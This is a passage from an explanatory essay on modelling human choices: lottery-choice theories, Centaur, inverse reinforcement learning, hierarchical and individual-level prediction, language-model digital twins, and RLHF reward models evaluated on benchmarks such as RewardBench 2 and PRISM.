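The utility curve that the network learned looked much like the ones economists had proposed, with each extra dollar worth less than the one before and losses treated differently from gains. It predicted choices better than any of their formulas, and the network needed only a quarter of the data to learn it. With as little data as earlier studies had, however, the economists' formulas usually predicted better. Cumulative prospect theory also predicted better than the original version on small amounts of data but worse on large ones. None of 21 other well-known theories outperformed prospect theory on the full dataset.

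The general network predicts well but explains little, so Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems where simpler theories' predictions were worst compared with the network's. Many involved a *dominated* gamble, one whose outcomes are all worse than the other gamble's. Others offered a choice between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble. The researchers built the *mixture of theories* model to handle these cases. It has two utility curves, one of which gives losses extra weight, and two probability curves, one of which exaggerates small probabilities. Neural networks take both gambles as input and set how the curves are blended. The model predicts that people choose every dominated gamble at the same rate. It performed about as well as the general network and needed less data.

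The researchers also adjusted the mixture to fit individual participants. On the participants' choices that were not used for fitting, its mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. This means its typical error was about 24 percentage points rather than 25, a small gain for a much more complicated model.

The results are strong evidence against combining one fixed utility curve with a simple Boltzmann rule. In the mixture, $20 can be worth more or less depending on the alternative. IRL usually infers a single reward function, and no single function would reproduce this behaviour under the Boltzmann rule. But people might still value money consistently and make different mistakes on different problems.

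### Combining theory with machine learning

Before large datasets existed, the most successful model of lottery choices was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which Ido Erev and colleagues published in 2017. BEAST combines each gamble's expected value with the results of imagined draws from it. Some draws are biased, including one kind that treats all outcomes as equally likely, so a 1% chance of winning can influence the decision as much as a 99% chance of losing.

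Researchers compared such models in public competitions. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports that in the 2015 competition, common machine learning methods did very badly and no version of prospect theory reached the top ten. The winner was a small modification of BEAST that used no machine learning. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) attributes the success of psychological models to the shortage of data. A flexible model trained on a few problems tends to learn patterns peculiar to those problems, while a psychological theory starts with some useful assumptions.

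BEAST-GB, a model that used both approaches, won the next competition, CPC18. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a combination of BEAST and gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first trees predict that 60% of people will choose A in a type of problem where 70% do, the next tree adds part of the missing 10 percentage points. BEAST-GB gives the trees features based on BEAST's theory, so they don't have to learn everything from payoffs and probabilities.

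According to Plonsky and colleagues, BEAST-GB beat both dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on large amounts of data. They conclude that a behavioural theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful and the theory alone predicts poorly. They also used BEAST-GB to improve BEAST.

BEAST-GB also reportedly predicted choices in new experimental settings better than direct empirical generalization, which carries the choices observed in one setting over to another. If 62% of people chose the certain $20 in one experiment, direct generalization would predict 62% in the next. A model can do better because the 62% is partly due to chance and the model has learned from many problems. This test matters more than another accurate prediction on the original dataset. But all the settings involved choices between stylised options, so the result doesn't show that the model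 would predict choices about careers or medical treatment.

Researchers can also use theory to generate training data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* trained a neural network on synthetic choices, then adjusted it to human ones. The network's mean squared error on CPC18 was 0.0048, a typical miss of about 7 percentage points. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tried a similar approach for lotteries described in words, using 20,000 numerical problems with choices generated by BEAST.

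Flexible models have also done well in games. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, a neural network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories, using data on more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games.

Srivastava and Sifar (2022) find such close fits surprising in *Over-precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, because people's choices between lotteries are partly random. BEAST already explained more than 90% of the variance in people's choices. Averaging partly explains the close fits, since random changes in individual answers largely cancel out over a big group. When several models are close to the noise ceiling, small differences between them are weak evidence about how people choose. The mixture of theories and the general network differ by less than 7 majority choices in every 1,000.

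### Bias in the lottery data

A model can also learn peculiarities of the people in its dataset. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found evidence of this in choices13k, which Peterson and colleagues had collected online. Even when one gamble was dominated, meaning plainly worse than the other, participants' choices were unusually close to an even split. The researchers suspected that these participants were choosing more randomly than people in laboratory studies.

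They tested this by adding a model of the extra randomness to a neural network trained on laboratory data. The combined model predicted choices13k better than any other model except those trained on choices13k itself. Much of the apparent difference between the datasets could therefore come from noise rather than from differences in how people valued the gambles.

Suppose one answer in five is a random click. A gamble that every attentive person rejects will still get 10% of the choices, and a 90% to 10% split on another problem will become 82% to 18%. A model that reproduces these figures predicts the data correctly, but that doesn't show that some people like inferior gambles. The mixture of theories has a separate setting for dominated gambles, which may partly reflect how often participants weren't paying attention.

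This criticism doesn't invalidate every finding by Peterson and colleagues. They replicated their main results on 1,000 problems with new participants, so the results are unlikely to be a fluke of the first group. But the new participants could easily have had the same habits if they took part under similar conditions. Any model trained and tested on choices13k has the same limitation, because random clicking affects both the training and the test data.

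### Centaur and its critics

Lottery models can't predict how people memorise a list or learn which slot machine pays best. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur to cover many such tasks with one model. They started with Llama, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on written versions of 160 psychology experiments. This dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. It includes choices13k and CPC18, so any bias in those lottery data could affect Centaur too.

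Binz and colleagues left some participants out of Centaur's training data. Centaur predicted these participants' choices better than existing cognitive models, most of which were designed for particular tasks. It also predicted people's choices well in harder tests, which used familiar tasks with a new story or a changed structure, and tasks from areas that the training data didn't cover.

In the version published in *Nature* in 2025, the researchers also had Centaur perform some tasks itself. In one, its average score was statistically equivalent to people's, within a margin of 3 points. In another, some people repeat whatever was rewarded last time, while others plan using their knowledge of how the task works. Centaur reproduced the range of strategies, including mixtures of the two. This is better than matching only the average, but simulating a realistic population doesn't require identifying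 each person's strategy.

The main dispute is whether these results show anything about how people think. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. A theory of memory should rule some things out, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, but they argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce even that if it were in the training data. They also note that Centaur received text-only versions of the experiments, which people never took, so its tasks were not quite the same as theirs.

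*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the related objection that two systems can give the same answers even if only one of them thinks at all like a human. Treating matching behaviour as evidence of human-like cognition requires a defence of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. According to the paper, Centaur's developers assume functionalism without defending it.

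These objections don't make Centaur's predictions less accurate. Orr and colleagues praise the dataset and accept that the model predicts behaviour across many tasks. They also say its developers claimed less in the published paper than in the preprint, which presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. The criticism matters most for uses that depend on knowing why people chose as they did, such as deciding whether someone has made a mistake.

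Marcel Binz, who led the project, has acknowledged that the participants were mainly educated people from industrialised Western countries (Whalen, *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*). The team planned to quadruple the training data and include a wider range of people. Binz also said that other researchers needed to validate the model, which his team had made freely available.

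### Which models estimate a reward

Most of the models that predict best do not estimate a reward. Utility curves are closer to IRL, because researchers use a choice rule to infer them from choices.

| Model | What it says about people's goals |
| --- | --- |
| Expected utility and prospect theory | How much each sum of money is worth |
| Mixture of theories | How much it is worth in a given problem |
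| BEAST | Takes money as the goal and describes errors in pursuing it |
| General network, BEAST-GB and Centaur | Nothing directly; they predict choices |

Even a utility curve can explain a choice wrongly. The square-root curve explains why people prefer the certain $20 by assuming that each additional dollar matters less to them. But someone who values every dollar equally would also prefer the $20 if they treated the gamble's 50% chance as 40%, because they would then value the gamble at $18. An adviser should respect the choice of someone to whom extra money matters less, but might tell someone who underestimates the chance of winning that the gamble is better than they think.

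Choices on many different lotteries can help distinguish between these explanations if the researcher assumes that the curves stay the same across problems. Peterson and colleagues' results make that assumption doubtful.

### Language models expect people to be rational

General-purpose language models also make predictions about people, usually without special training. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five of them to predict what a participant in choices13k would choose, sometimes immediately and sometimes after reasoning step by step. They then measured how well the predictions correlated with people's choices and with the option that had the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two moved together perfectly.

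| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with higher expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with reasoning | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| People | n/a | 0.48 |

When GPT-4o used reasoning, it almost always predicted that people would choose the option with the higher expected value. People actually chose that option much less consistently. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

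Some of the gap may arise because the reasoning models picked one option for each problem, while the human data recorded the share of people choosing each option. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found a similar pattern when they asked the models for the share directly. Immediate answers had other problems; for example, GPT-4-Turbo's sometimes seemed unaffected by the probabilities.

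In a second experiment, which is much closer to IRL, the models saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what the person liked. Across 47 such cases, GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's inferences about the same choices. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though they often don't themselves.

This agreement could make errors hard to notice. A language model might infer that the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts prefers the expensive brand, and a person checking that inference could easily make the same mistake. Comparing a model's judgements with human judgements is therefore a poor test of whether it has inferred someone's real preferences.

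The models in the study date from 2024, and the results may not hold for current ones. When reasoning step by step, the more capable models tested generally assumed people were more rational, so greater capability alone may not correct the error. Training on human choices can help. In earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues, Binz and Eric Schulz tuned a language model on choices13k, and it was about as accurate as Peterson and colleagues' models.

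## Predicting one person instead of the average

Suppose 70% of a town's morning drives are on the motorway and the rest are on back streets. The drivers could all be switchers, who each take the motorway on a random 70% of mornings, or they could be loyalists, 70% of whom always take the motorway and 30% of whom never do.

Suppose that in a town of switchers, every driver takes the motorway on a random 70% of mornings, while in a town of loyalists, 70% of drivers always take it and the rest never do. A model fitted to either town as a whole gives every driver a 70% chance of taking the motorway. It is calibrated in both towns, and a forecast of "motorway" for everyone is right 70% of the time in both. Among switchers, the forecast is sometimes wrong for every driver, and no model could do better without more information about the particular morning. Among loyalists, it is wrong about the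 same 30% of drivers every time, and a model that included each driver's habit would always be right.

The inferred reward has the same problem. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, a 70% share under the Boltzmann rule implies that the motorway is worth $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ more than the back streets. If the council adds a toll that lowers the motorway's reward by 0.85, the model predicts an even split. Boltzmann-rational switchers would split evenly, because the fitted reward describes each of them. It describes none of the loyalists, whose preferences are strong enough that they would hardly change routes. Pooling the judgements of raters who disagree about AI answers can cause the same problem.

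### What a second choice reveals

A snapshot records one choice from each of many people. It would show about 70 motorway trips per 100 drivers in either town, and a million more drivers would only make the 70% more precise. A second morning from the same drivers separates the towns immediately:

| Roads taken on two mornings | Switchers | Loyalists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway both times | 49% | 70% |
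| One of each | 42% | 0% |
| Back streets both times | 9% | 30% |

*Test-retest reliability* is how often people give the same answer when someone asks them again. It is 58% for the switchers and 100% for the loyalists. If $r$ is the share of people who repeat their choice between two options, the best possible accuracy lies within these limits:

$$r\;\le\;\text{best accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}$$

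For the switchers, the upper limit is exactly 70%. If people repeat 80% of their choices, even a perfect model of each person will be right between 80% and 89% of the time. The formula assumes that each person has a fixed probability of choosing each option and that the two choices are independent. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes them look more predictable than they are.

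A model's accuracy in predicting a person's choices can exceed the reliability of those choices. Ben takes the back streets nine mornings in ten, so his choices on two random mornings match 82% of the time, but a forecast of "back streets" every day is right 90% of the time. Ben's earlier choice is a worse guide to his next one than the forecast because it was sometimes one of his rare motorway trips.

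As with completeness, the limit also depends on what the model knows, so adding traffic reports could make Ben easier to predict.

### Separate fits and shared fits

The simplest way to use repeated records is to fit a separate model to each person. With ten recorded trips, however, a driver's observed share of motorway trips typically differs from their true share by about 14 percentage points. If a driver happened to take the motorway all ten times, the model would give it a probability of 100%, and the log-likelihood would fall to minus infinity the first time they took the back streets.

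A separate fit for each person is more likely to beat the group average when people differ more. Suppose drivers take the motorway on 70% of trips on average, and the true share varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The group average then estimates a driver's share better than that driver's own trips do, until the researcher has about 20 of them.

A *hierarchical model* combines the two. It estimates how much people vary and uses that to decide how far to trust each person's own record. If the drivers' true shares follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, the estimate for one driver is

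$$\hat p=\frac{20\times0.70+\text{motorway trips}}{20+\text{all trips}}$$

The group data count as much as 20 imaginary trips, 14 of them on the motorway. The figure of 20 comes from the 10-point spread. If each driver almost always took their own usual route, that figure would be close to zero, and a single real trip would be almost enough to tell which route a driver prefers.

| Driver's record | Group average | Separate fit | Hierarchical model |
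| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 of 10 on the motorway | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| 2 of 10 on the motorway | 70% | 20% | 53% |
| 20 of 100 on the motorway | 70% | 20% | 28% |

In IRL, the same approach applies to reward weights. The distribution of weights across the group becomes the prior for each person, and Bayesian IRL updates that prior using the person's choices.

Hierarchical models have a lower average error than the alternatives if they describe the group correctly, but they are least accurate about unusual people. A driver whose true share of motorway trips is only 20% will typically take the motorway on 2 trips out of 10. The hierarchical model still predicts that this driver will probably take the motorway tomorrow. The calculation is correct, because most drivers in this group with that record do have a higher true share. But a system that acted on the estimate would serve this driver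 poorly.

Researchers also use "hierarchical" in a weaker sense, for models that draw each simulated person's parameter values at random from a distribution. *Modeling decisions from experience* (Sharma and Dutt, 2017) compared these with models that use the same values for everyone. In the experiments it studied, people press two unlabelled buttons as often as they like to see what each pays, then make one choice that counts. The models with a single set of values explained individual choices better on new problems like those used for fitting.

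The random draws allow for differences between people, but the models don't learn which values belong to which person. Suppose 70% of a town's drivers always take the motorway and the rest always take back streets. A model that assigned those labels at random in the same proportions would match the overall split but be right about only 58% of drivers. Predicting "motorway" for everyone would be right about 70%. The result is therefore a reason for caution about random variation, but we can infer little from it about hierarchical models that estimate each person's values.

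### Risk-takers in a balloon game

Sorting people into types takes fewer resources than modelling each person. *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2019) tried this with 23 university students in Beijing. The students played a game in which each pump of a balloon earned 10 points, but a burst lost everything earned on that balloon. The balloon was equally likely to burst at any number of pumps from 1 to 128. The best plan was to stop at 64 pumps, but the students averaged 29.

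The researchers fitted maximum entropy IRL to all the students, then split them at the median number of pumps and fitted each half separately. The reward depended on 11 features, including the number of pumps so far and whether the previous balloon had burst at this point. They trained on half the data and tested on the rest.

| Students | Average pumps | Test log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
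| Everyone | 29.0 | −1.36 |
| Risk-prone half | 38.8 | −0.89 |
| Risk-averse half | 18.4 | −1.40 |

The two halves' scores average about −1.15, so splitting the students probably improved the predictions overall. It is harder to tell which students benefited, because the paper doesn't give the shared model's score for each half. The risk-prone students may have been easier to predict under any model.

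The fitted weights also differed. The current number of pumps mattered more for the risk-prone students, while the risk-averse students relied more on what had happened to earlier balloons. The researchers describe these as differences in reward, but a student who stops early after a burst may just now think the next balloon is more likely to burst. A system that mistook this change in belief for a dislike of large balloons would misunderstand the student, as an observer could misunderstand a pessimistic Ben.

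Each student played only 30 balloons, which the researchers considered too few to fit a separate model for each person. Splitting the students into two groups at the median is a reasonable compromise with so little data, but a student just above the median probably has more in common with one just below it than with the boldest player.

### Learned personal embeddings

A neural network can learn how people differ without anyone naming the differences in advance. It stores a short list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each person and adjusts these numbers during training along with its other parameters. People who behave alike end up with similar embeddings.

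Song, Niv and Cai (2021), in *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Understand Human Reward Learning*, tested this on 102 people recruited online. Each person played 18 games of 30 rounds, trying to learn which colours, shapes and patterns earned points. Each round had 64 possible choices, so random guessing would give the person's actual choice a probability of 1.6%. The best psychological model, with separate parameters for each person, gave it an average probability of 22%. A neural network with the same parameters for everyone raised this by about 4 percentage points. It did worse than the psychological model only in the first round of each game, when it had no data on the player yet.

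Adding an embedding of three numbers per person improved the predictions only slightly, mostly in the first two rounds. After that, the player's own recent choices provided much of the information the network needed. But the embedding made a large difference when the researchers used the network to simulate players. Without it, the network reproduced the group's averages, but the simulated players all had about the same habits. Adding the embedding made the simulated group vary as much as the real one in how many features people selected and how often they changed their minds.

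A model can get much better at representing differences between people while its predictive score improves only slightly. Embeddings are limited in practice because a new person doesn't have one until the network has trained on some of their choices.

Song and colleagues also point out that nobody can measure the best possible score in a game like this. A researcher would need to put the same person in the same situation twice, but each round depends on everything the player has already seen. Test-retest reliability can therefore be measured for a questionnaire but not for most of what people do over time, and Ben's commute falls somewhere between the two.

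### The individual track of CPC18

BEAST-GB won the CPC18 competition's track for predicting average choices. In a separate track, entrants predicted the choices of individual participants. Plonsky and colleagues describe this track in the supplement to the 2019 version of their paper.

The organisers randomly picked 30 people from an experiment in which each person faced 30 lottery problems and made 25 choices on each. They hid five of each person's problems. Competitors could study the person's 625 choices on the other 25 problems and the choices of at least 90 other people on each hidden problem. They had to predict how often the person chose option B in each block of five choices on the hidden problems.

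None of the 12 entries beat the simplest baseline, which predicted that each person would do whatever the average participant had done on the same problem.

| Method | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Same as the average person | 0.0940 |
| Winning entry | 0.0941 |
| Second-placed entry | 0.0942 |
| Factorization machine | 0.0963 |
| Third-placed entry | 0.0971 |

The winning entry was a version of the average, calculated from a selected part of the data. The second-placed entry used a variant of BEAST for people whose other choices resembled that model's predictions, and the average for everyone else. The factorization machine was the organisers' own best attempt to use personal data. Like a film recommendation service, it learns a few numbers for each person and each problem, then combines them to make a prediction.

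In a survey after the competition, the 19 respondents who had tried to build an entry for this track reported spending an average of 85 hours, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Only 5 of them said they had found a model that beat the baselines.

An error of 0.094 means that predictions typically missed by 31 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the winner of the track on average choices. Some of this error was unavoidable because five choices are a small sample, but if those choices were independent, chance could account for at most 0.05. The rest must come from differences between people or from people repeating themselves within a block. There was probably still something to predict about each person that the predictions didn't capture, even with 625 choices on other problems to draw on.

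With only 30 people, the tiny differences at the top of the table are not meaningful. The lack of any clear improvement is more informative. Someone who takes more risks than average on one lottery may not do so on the next, and if so, even a long record of that person's choices is of little use for predicting their choice on a new problem.

### Digital twins

Language models offer another way to use a personal record. A *digital twin* is a language model that is given information about one person, usually in its prompt, and answers questions as that person would. Companies already sell them for market research. The hope is that the model can draw on broad information about human behaviour to work out what a person's old answers imply about a new question, which the CPC18 entries failed to do.

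The most thorough test is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), by a group based mainly at Columbia University. Its participants had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers created a digital twin of each person by putting all of that person's answers into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article.

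They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is $1-1/6=0.83$. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people between the real answers and the twins' answers, which measures whether people who answer higher than others have twins that do too.

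| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than that of random answers, which score 0.629 because two numbers picked anywhere on the same scale usually aren't very far apart. Almost nine tenths of that improvement came from a prompt that contained nothing about the person. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which is well within the range of chance.

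The personal answers did improve the correlation, from 0.145 to 0.197. Accuracy and correlation can differ because twins can rank people correctly and still give the wrong answers. Suppose two people of similar background rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, and twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the twins built from full records distinguish the two people. In the real data for that question, full records raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

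A correlation of 0.197 is still weak. It explains about 4% of the variation between people. That may be enough for a company that wants a slightly better list of likely customers, but not for a system that has to decide what Ben in particular would want.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.252 from the real person's, by 0.175 from that of the same model with no personal information, and by 0.132 from that of a twin built from demographics. These results resemble the pull towards the average in a hierarchical model, except that a well-fitted hierarchical model relies on the average less as the personal record grows. The twins had more than 500 answers to draw on and were still closer to a stereotype than to the person.

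Peng and colleagues found other errors that went consistently in one direction. The twins answered factual questions almost perfectly and chose the rational answer more often than the people they modeled, much as language models did when predicting lottery choices. Their answers also showed more trust in other people and more comfort with hiring by algorithm. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. Errors like these also affect averages. The twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by about a third of a standard deviation, which the researchers compare to the error from surveying about ten people.

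Trying other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much. The best setting reached a correlation of 0.232, and twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1. Newer models might do better, but a more capable model won't necessarily reproduce a less capable person's mistakes more accurately.

### Where 85% and 88% came from

Two earlier studies reported figures that sound much better. According to Peng and colleagues, one built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. The other introduced the 500-question dataset that the Columbia group later used, and reported 88%.

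Both figures are the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own accuracy when answering the same questions again. In the 88% study, the twins' accuracy before this division was 72%, which implies that people reproduced their own answers with about 82% accuracy. That 72% is slightly lower than the 74.8% in the Columbia study, although the questions were different.

Dividing by retest accuracy is a sensible way to allow for human inconsistency, but it makes weak predictions look strong. If people were equally consistent on the Columbia questions, the twins there would have a relative accuracy of 91%, compared with 90% for the model with no personal information and 77% for random answers. The ratio can also exceed 100%. Ben repeats himself 82% of the time and a simple forecast is right about him 90% of the time, so the forecast's relative accuracy is 110%.

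The interview study also reported a much higher correlation than 0.20, but it calculated the correlation across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. The difference is easy to see with two people who rate three things from 1 to 7:

| | Holidays | Parking fines | Motorways |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Same prediction for both | 6 | 2 | 4 |

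Across the three questions, the shared prediction has a correlation of 0.94 with Ana's answers and 0.94 with Ben's. The correlations are high because the prediction reflects a preference most people have, for holidays over parking fines. But it contains no information about how people differ. Ana likes motorways and Ben doesn't, yet the prediction is the same for both. The correlation across people measures how well a prediction captures such differences.

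The earlier tests may also have been easier because they used well-known surveys and experiments, whose results could have been in the language models' training data. The Columbia study found some evidence of this. Its twins showed a strong tendency to stick with the default option in a classic experiment on that effect, but not in a new one designed to produce the same effect.

### Low average error and unusual people

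Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, looked for the same weakness using Facebook posts. They gave language models the posts of 125 people and had the models complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. They compared the resulting trait scores, which run from 1 to 5, with the people's real scores. They also ran the models without any posts, and drew random scores from the distribution found in an earlier survey of over 130,000 people.

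For openness to experience, GPT-4 missed by 0.50 points on average when it had a person's posts and answered one item at a time. It missed by 0.58 without the posts, and the random draws missed by 0.68. GPT-4 seems to have learned something from the posts, but two much smaller models, Gemma and Llama 3.1, missed by only 0.47 without them.

Dividing people by their real scores shows what was happening:

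| Real openness score | GPT-4's average error |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |

The median openness score in this group was 4.25 out of 5, so a model that describes nearly everyone as open will usually be close, but it will be badly wrong about people who aren't open. GPT-4 did worse than the random draws for the lowest-scoring quarter of the group.

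The posts helped in some cases. Llama's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68 when it had the posts and answered the whole questionnaire at once, and GPT-4 also used them well for that trait. But longer extracts didn't reliably reduce the errors. When the models received a person's real trait scores instead of the posts, GPT-4 was the best at turning them into consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. All four models were old by 2026, so the exact errors matter less than the method. Any claim that a twin accurately represents an individual should come with its error on unusual people and its score without any personal information.

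### Questions close to the record

Digital twins predict a person's answers better when the new question closely resembles ones the person has already answered. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used data from 301 young adult smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. Each twin received one smoker's profile and seven of that smoker's ratings, then predicted the other three on a five-point scale.

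The best twins predicted the exact rating 49% of the time for a message's content, 45% for how much it would help with cravings, and 49% for how much it would help with quitting. Language models without the person's past ratings were exactly right at most 39% of the time, and conventional statistical models at most 38%. After the researchers merged the ratings into negative, neutral and positive, the best twins were right 66–75% of the time.

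This is a real improvement, and seven ratings are easy to collect, but it doesn't show that the language model was necessary. The conventional models had information about each smoker, such as age and cigarettes per day, but not the smoker's past ratings. Some people rate nearly everything "very good", so predicting each person's most common past rating might have produced much of the same improvement. A fair comparison would include that rule, using the same seven ratings.

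Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, keep the twins but correct their answers afterwards. They call this calibration, which here means bringing simulated answers closer to real ones, not calibrating probabilities.

The method relies on a twin being able to get a person's answers wrong and still capture how the answers relate to each other. Suppose the twins' ratings show that people who dislike a film usually dislike its sequel slightly more. Ana's twin gives the original film 4 stars and the sequel 3.5, but Ana gave the original 2. The method ignores the twin's rating of the sequel, applies the relationship to Ana's real rating, and predicts 1.5.

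The researchers tested this on 500 users of MovieLens, a film rating site, and 250 films. They hid all the real ratings of one film and fitted a formula that predicts the twins' ratings of that film from the twins' ratings of the other 249. They then applied the formula to the users' real ratings of those 249 films. They repeated this process for every film.

| Prediction for a film with no real ratings | Correlation across people |
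| --- | --- |
| Twin's own answer | 0.349 |
| Twin's answer with the user's other ratings in the prompt | 0.406 |
| Corrected answer | 0.516 |

The last two rows use the same real ratings, so the improvement from 0.406 to 0.516 comes from handling them better. The language model evidently contained a lot of information about which films appeal to the same people but applied it poorly to a particular user. All ten versions of the correction the researchers tried did better than the uncorrected twins.

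They also tried the method on 13 kinds of twin built from the 500-question dataset. Across their experiments, the best version raised the correlation by 11% to 417%, though the larger figure could reflect a rise from only 0.05 to 0.26. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predictions are all too high or too low. This matters when judging how much someone would mind a toll, though not when ranking films.

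The correction suits film tastes because many people who like one thriller like others. It can't help much when people's answers to old questions are poor predictors of their answers to new ones, as seems to have been true of the CPC18 lotteries. It also needs real answers from each person. When only group totals are available, Fan and colleagues can still predict how many people will give each answer to a new question, but not which people.

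## Preference models trained on human comparisons

Companies that build chatbots need a way to score answers that have no single correct wording. They show a person two answers to the same request, record which one the person prefers, and train a preference model on many of these comparisons. The preference model scores new answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly. Engineers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and usually call the preference model a reward model.

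Most reward models give an answer the same score no matter who is asking. A developer who trains one on thousands of people's comparisons therefore assumes that those people want roughly the same things.

### From a comparison to a score

A typical reward model starts as an ordinary language model. It turns the request and one answer into a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a score, $r$. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

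Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices more probable. It does this by minimising the *logistic loss*, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write as

$$\text{loss}=\log\bigl(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}}\bigr)$$

Suppose a rater chooses an answer that the model scored at 0.5 over one that it scored at 1.0. The model had given that choice a probability of 38%, so the loss is 0.97. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, with a gradient of magnitude 0.62 on each, equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. If the model had scored the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one, the magnitude would be only 0.05.

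Maximum entropy IRL fits its weights in the same way and with the same choice rule. The main difference is the data. Ben spends time or money when he picks a road, whereas a rater usually gives up nothing by clicking on an answer, and may reward one that sounds right without checking it. But a comparison is easier to interpret than a drive, because the researcher knows which two options the rater saw. To interpret a drive, the researcher needs a map and a theory of what traffic the driver expected.

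Comparisons also leave some of the reward undetermined. Each comparison involves a single request, so adding 100 points to the reward for every answer to one request changes none of the predicted choices. The data can therefore show that one poem is better than another, but not whether a good poem is worth more than a good recipe.

### Accuracy on benchmarks and on people

RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues' benchmark, contains 1,865 requests. For most of them, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best of more than 100 models tested was the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 84.1% across six subjects. It scored 98.4% at recognising answers that stayed on topic, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter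 "u".

These scores measure whether a model can recognise a correct answer. Malik and colleagues chose that approach partly because people's preferences are subjective. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a rival benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), uses human preferences as well as correct answers. Its developers found that, among the top models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after RLHF.

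Reward models are much worse at predicting what particular people like. The PRISM dataset (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) records 1,500 people's judgements of chatbot answers, with an identifier for each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-V2 predicted 60.3% of PRISM choices between two answers, where guessing would get 50%. A model trained on everyone's PRISM comparisons reached 64.4%. *PEBS* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 64.0%, for people whose comparisons were left out of the model's training. That was only about 3 percentage points better than a model with one fourteenth as many parameters.

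Whether 64% is a poor result depends on how often raters agree. The limits given earlier for one person's repeated choices also apply to two different raters. If two randomly chosen raters agree on 70% of comparisons, the best model that ignores who is rating will be right between 70% and 82% of the time. But the agreement rate can't be measured from PRISM, because each participant wrote their own requests and so judged different answers from everyone else.

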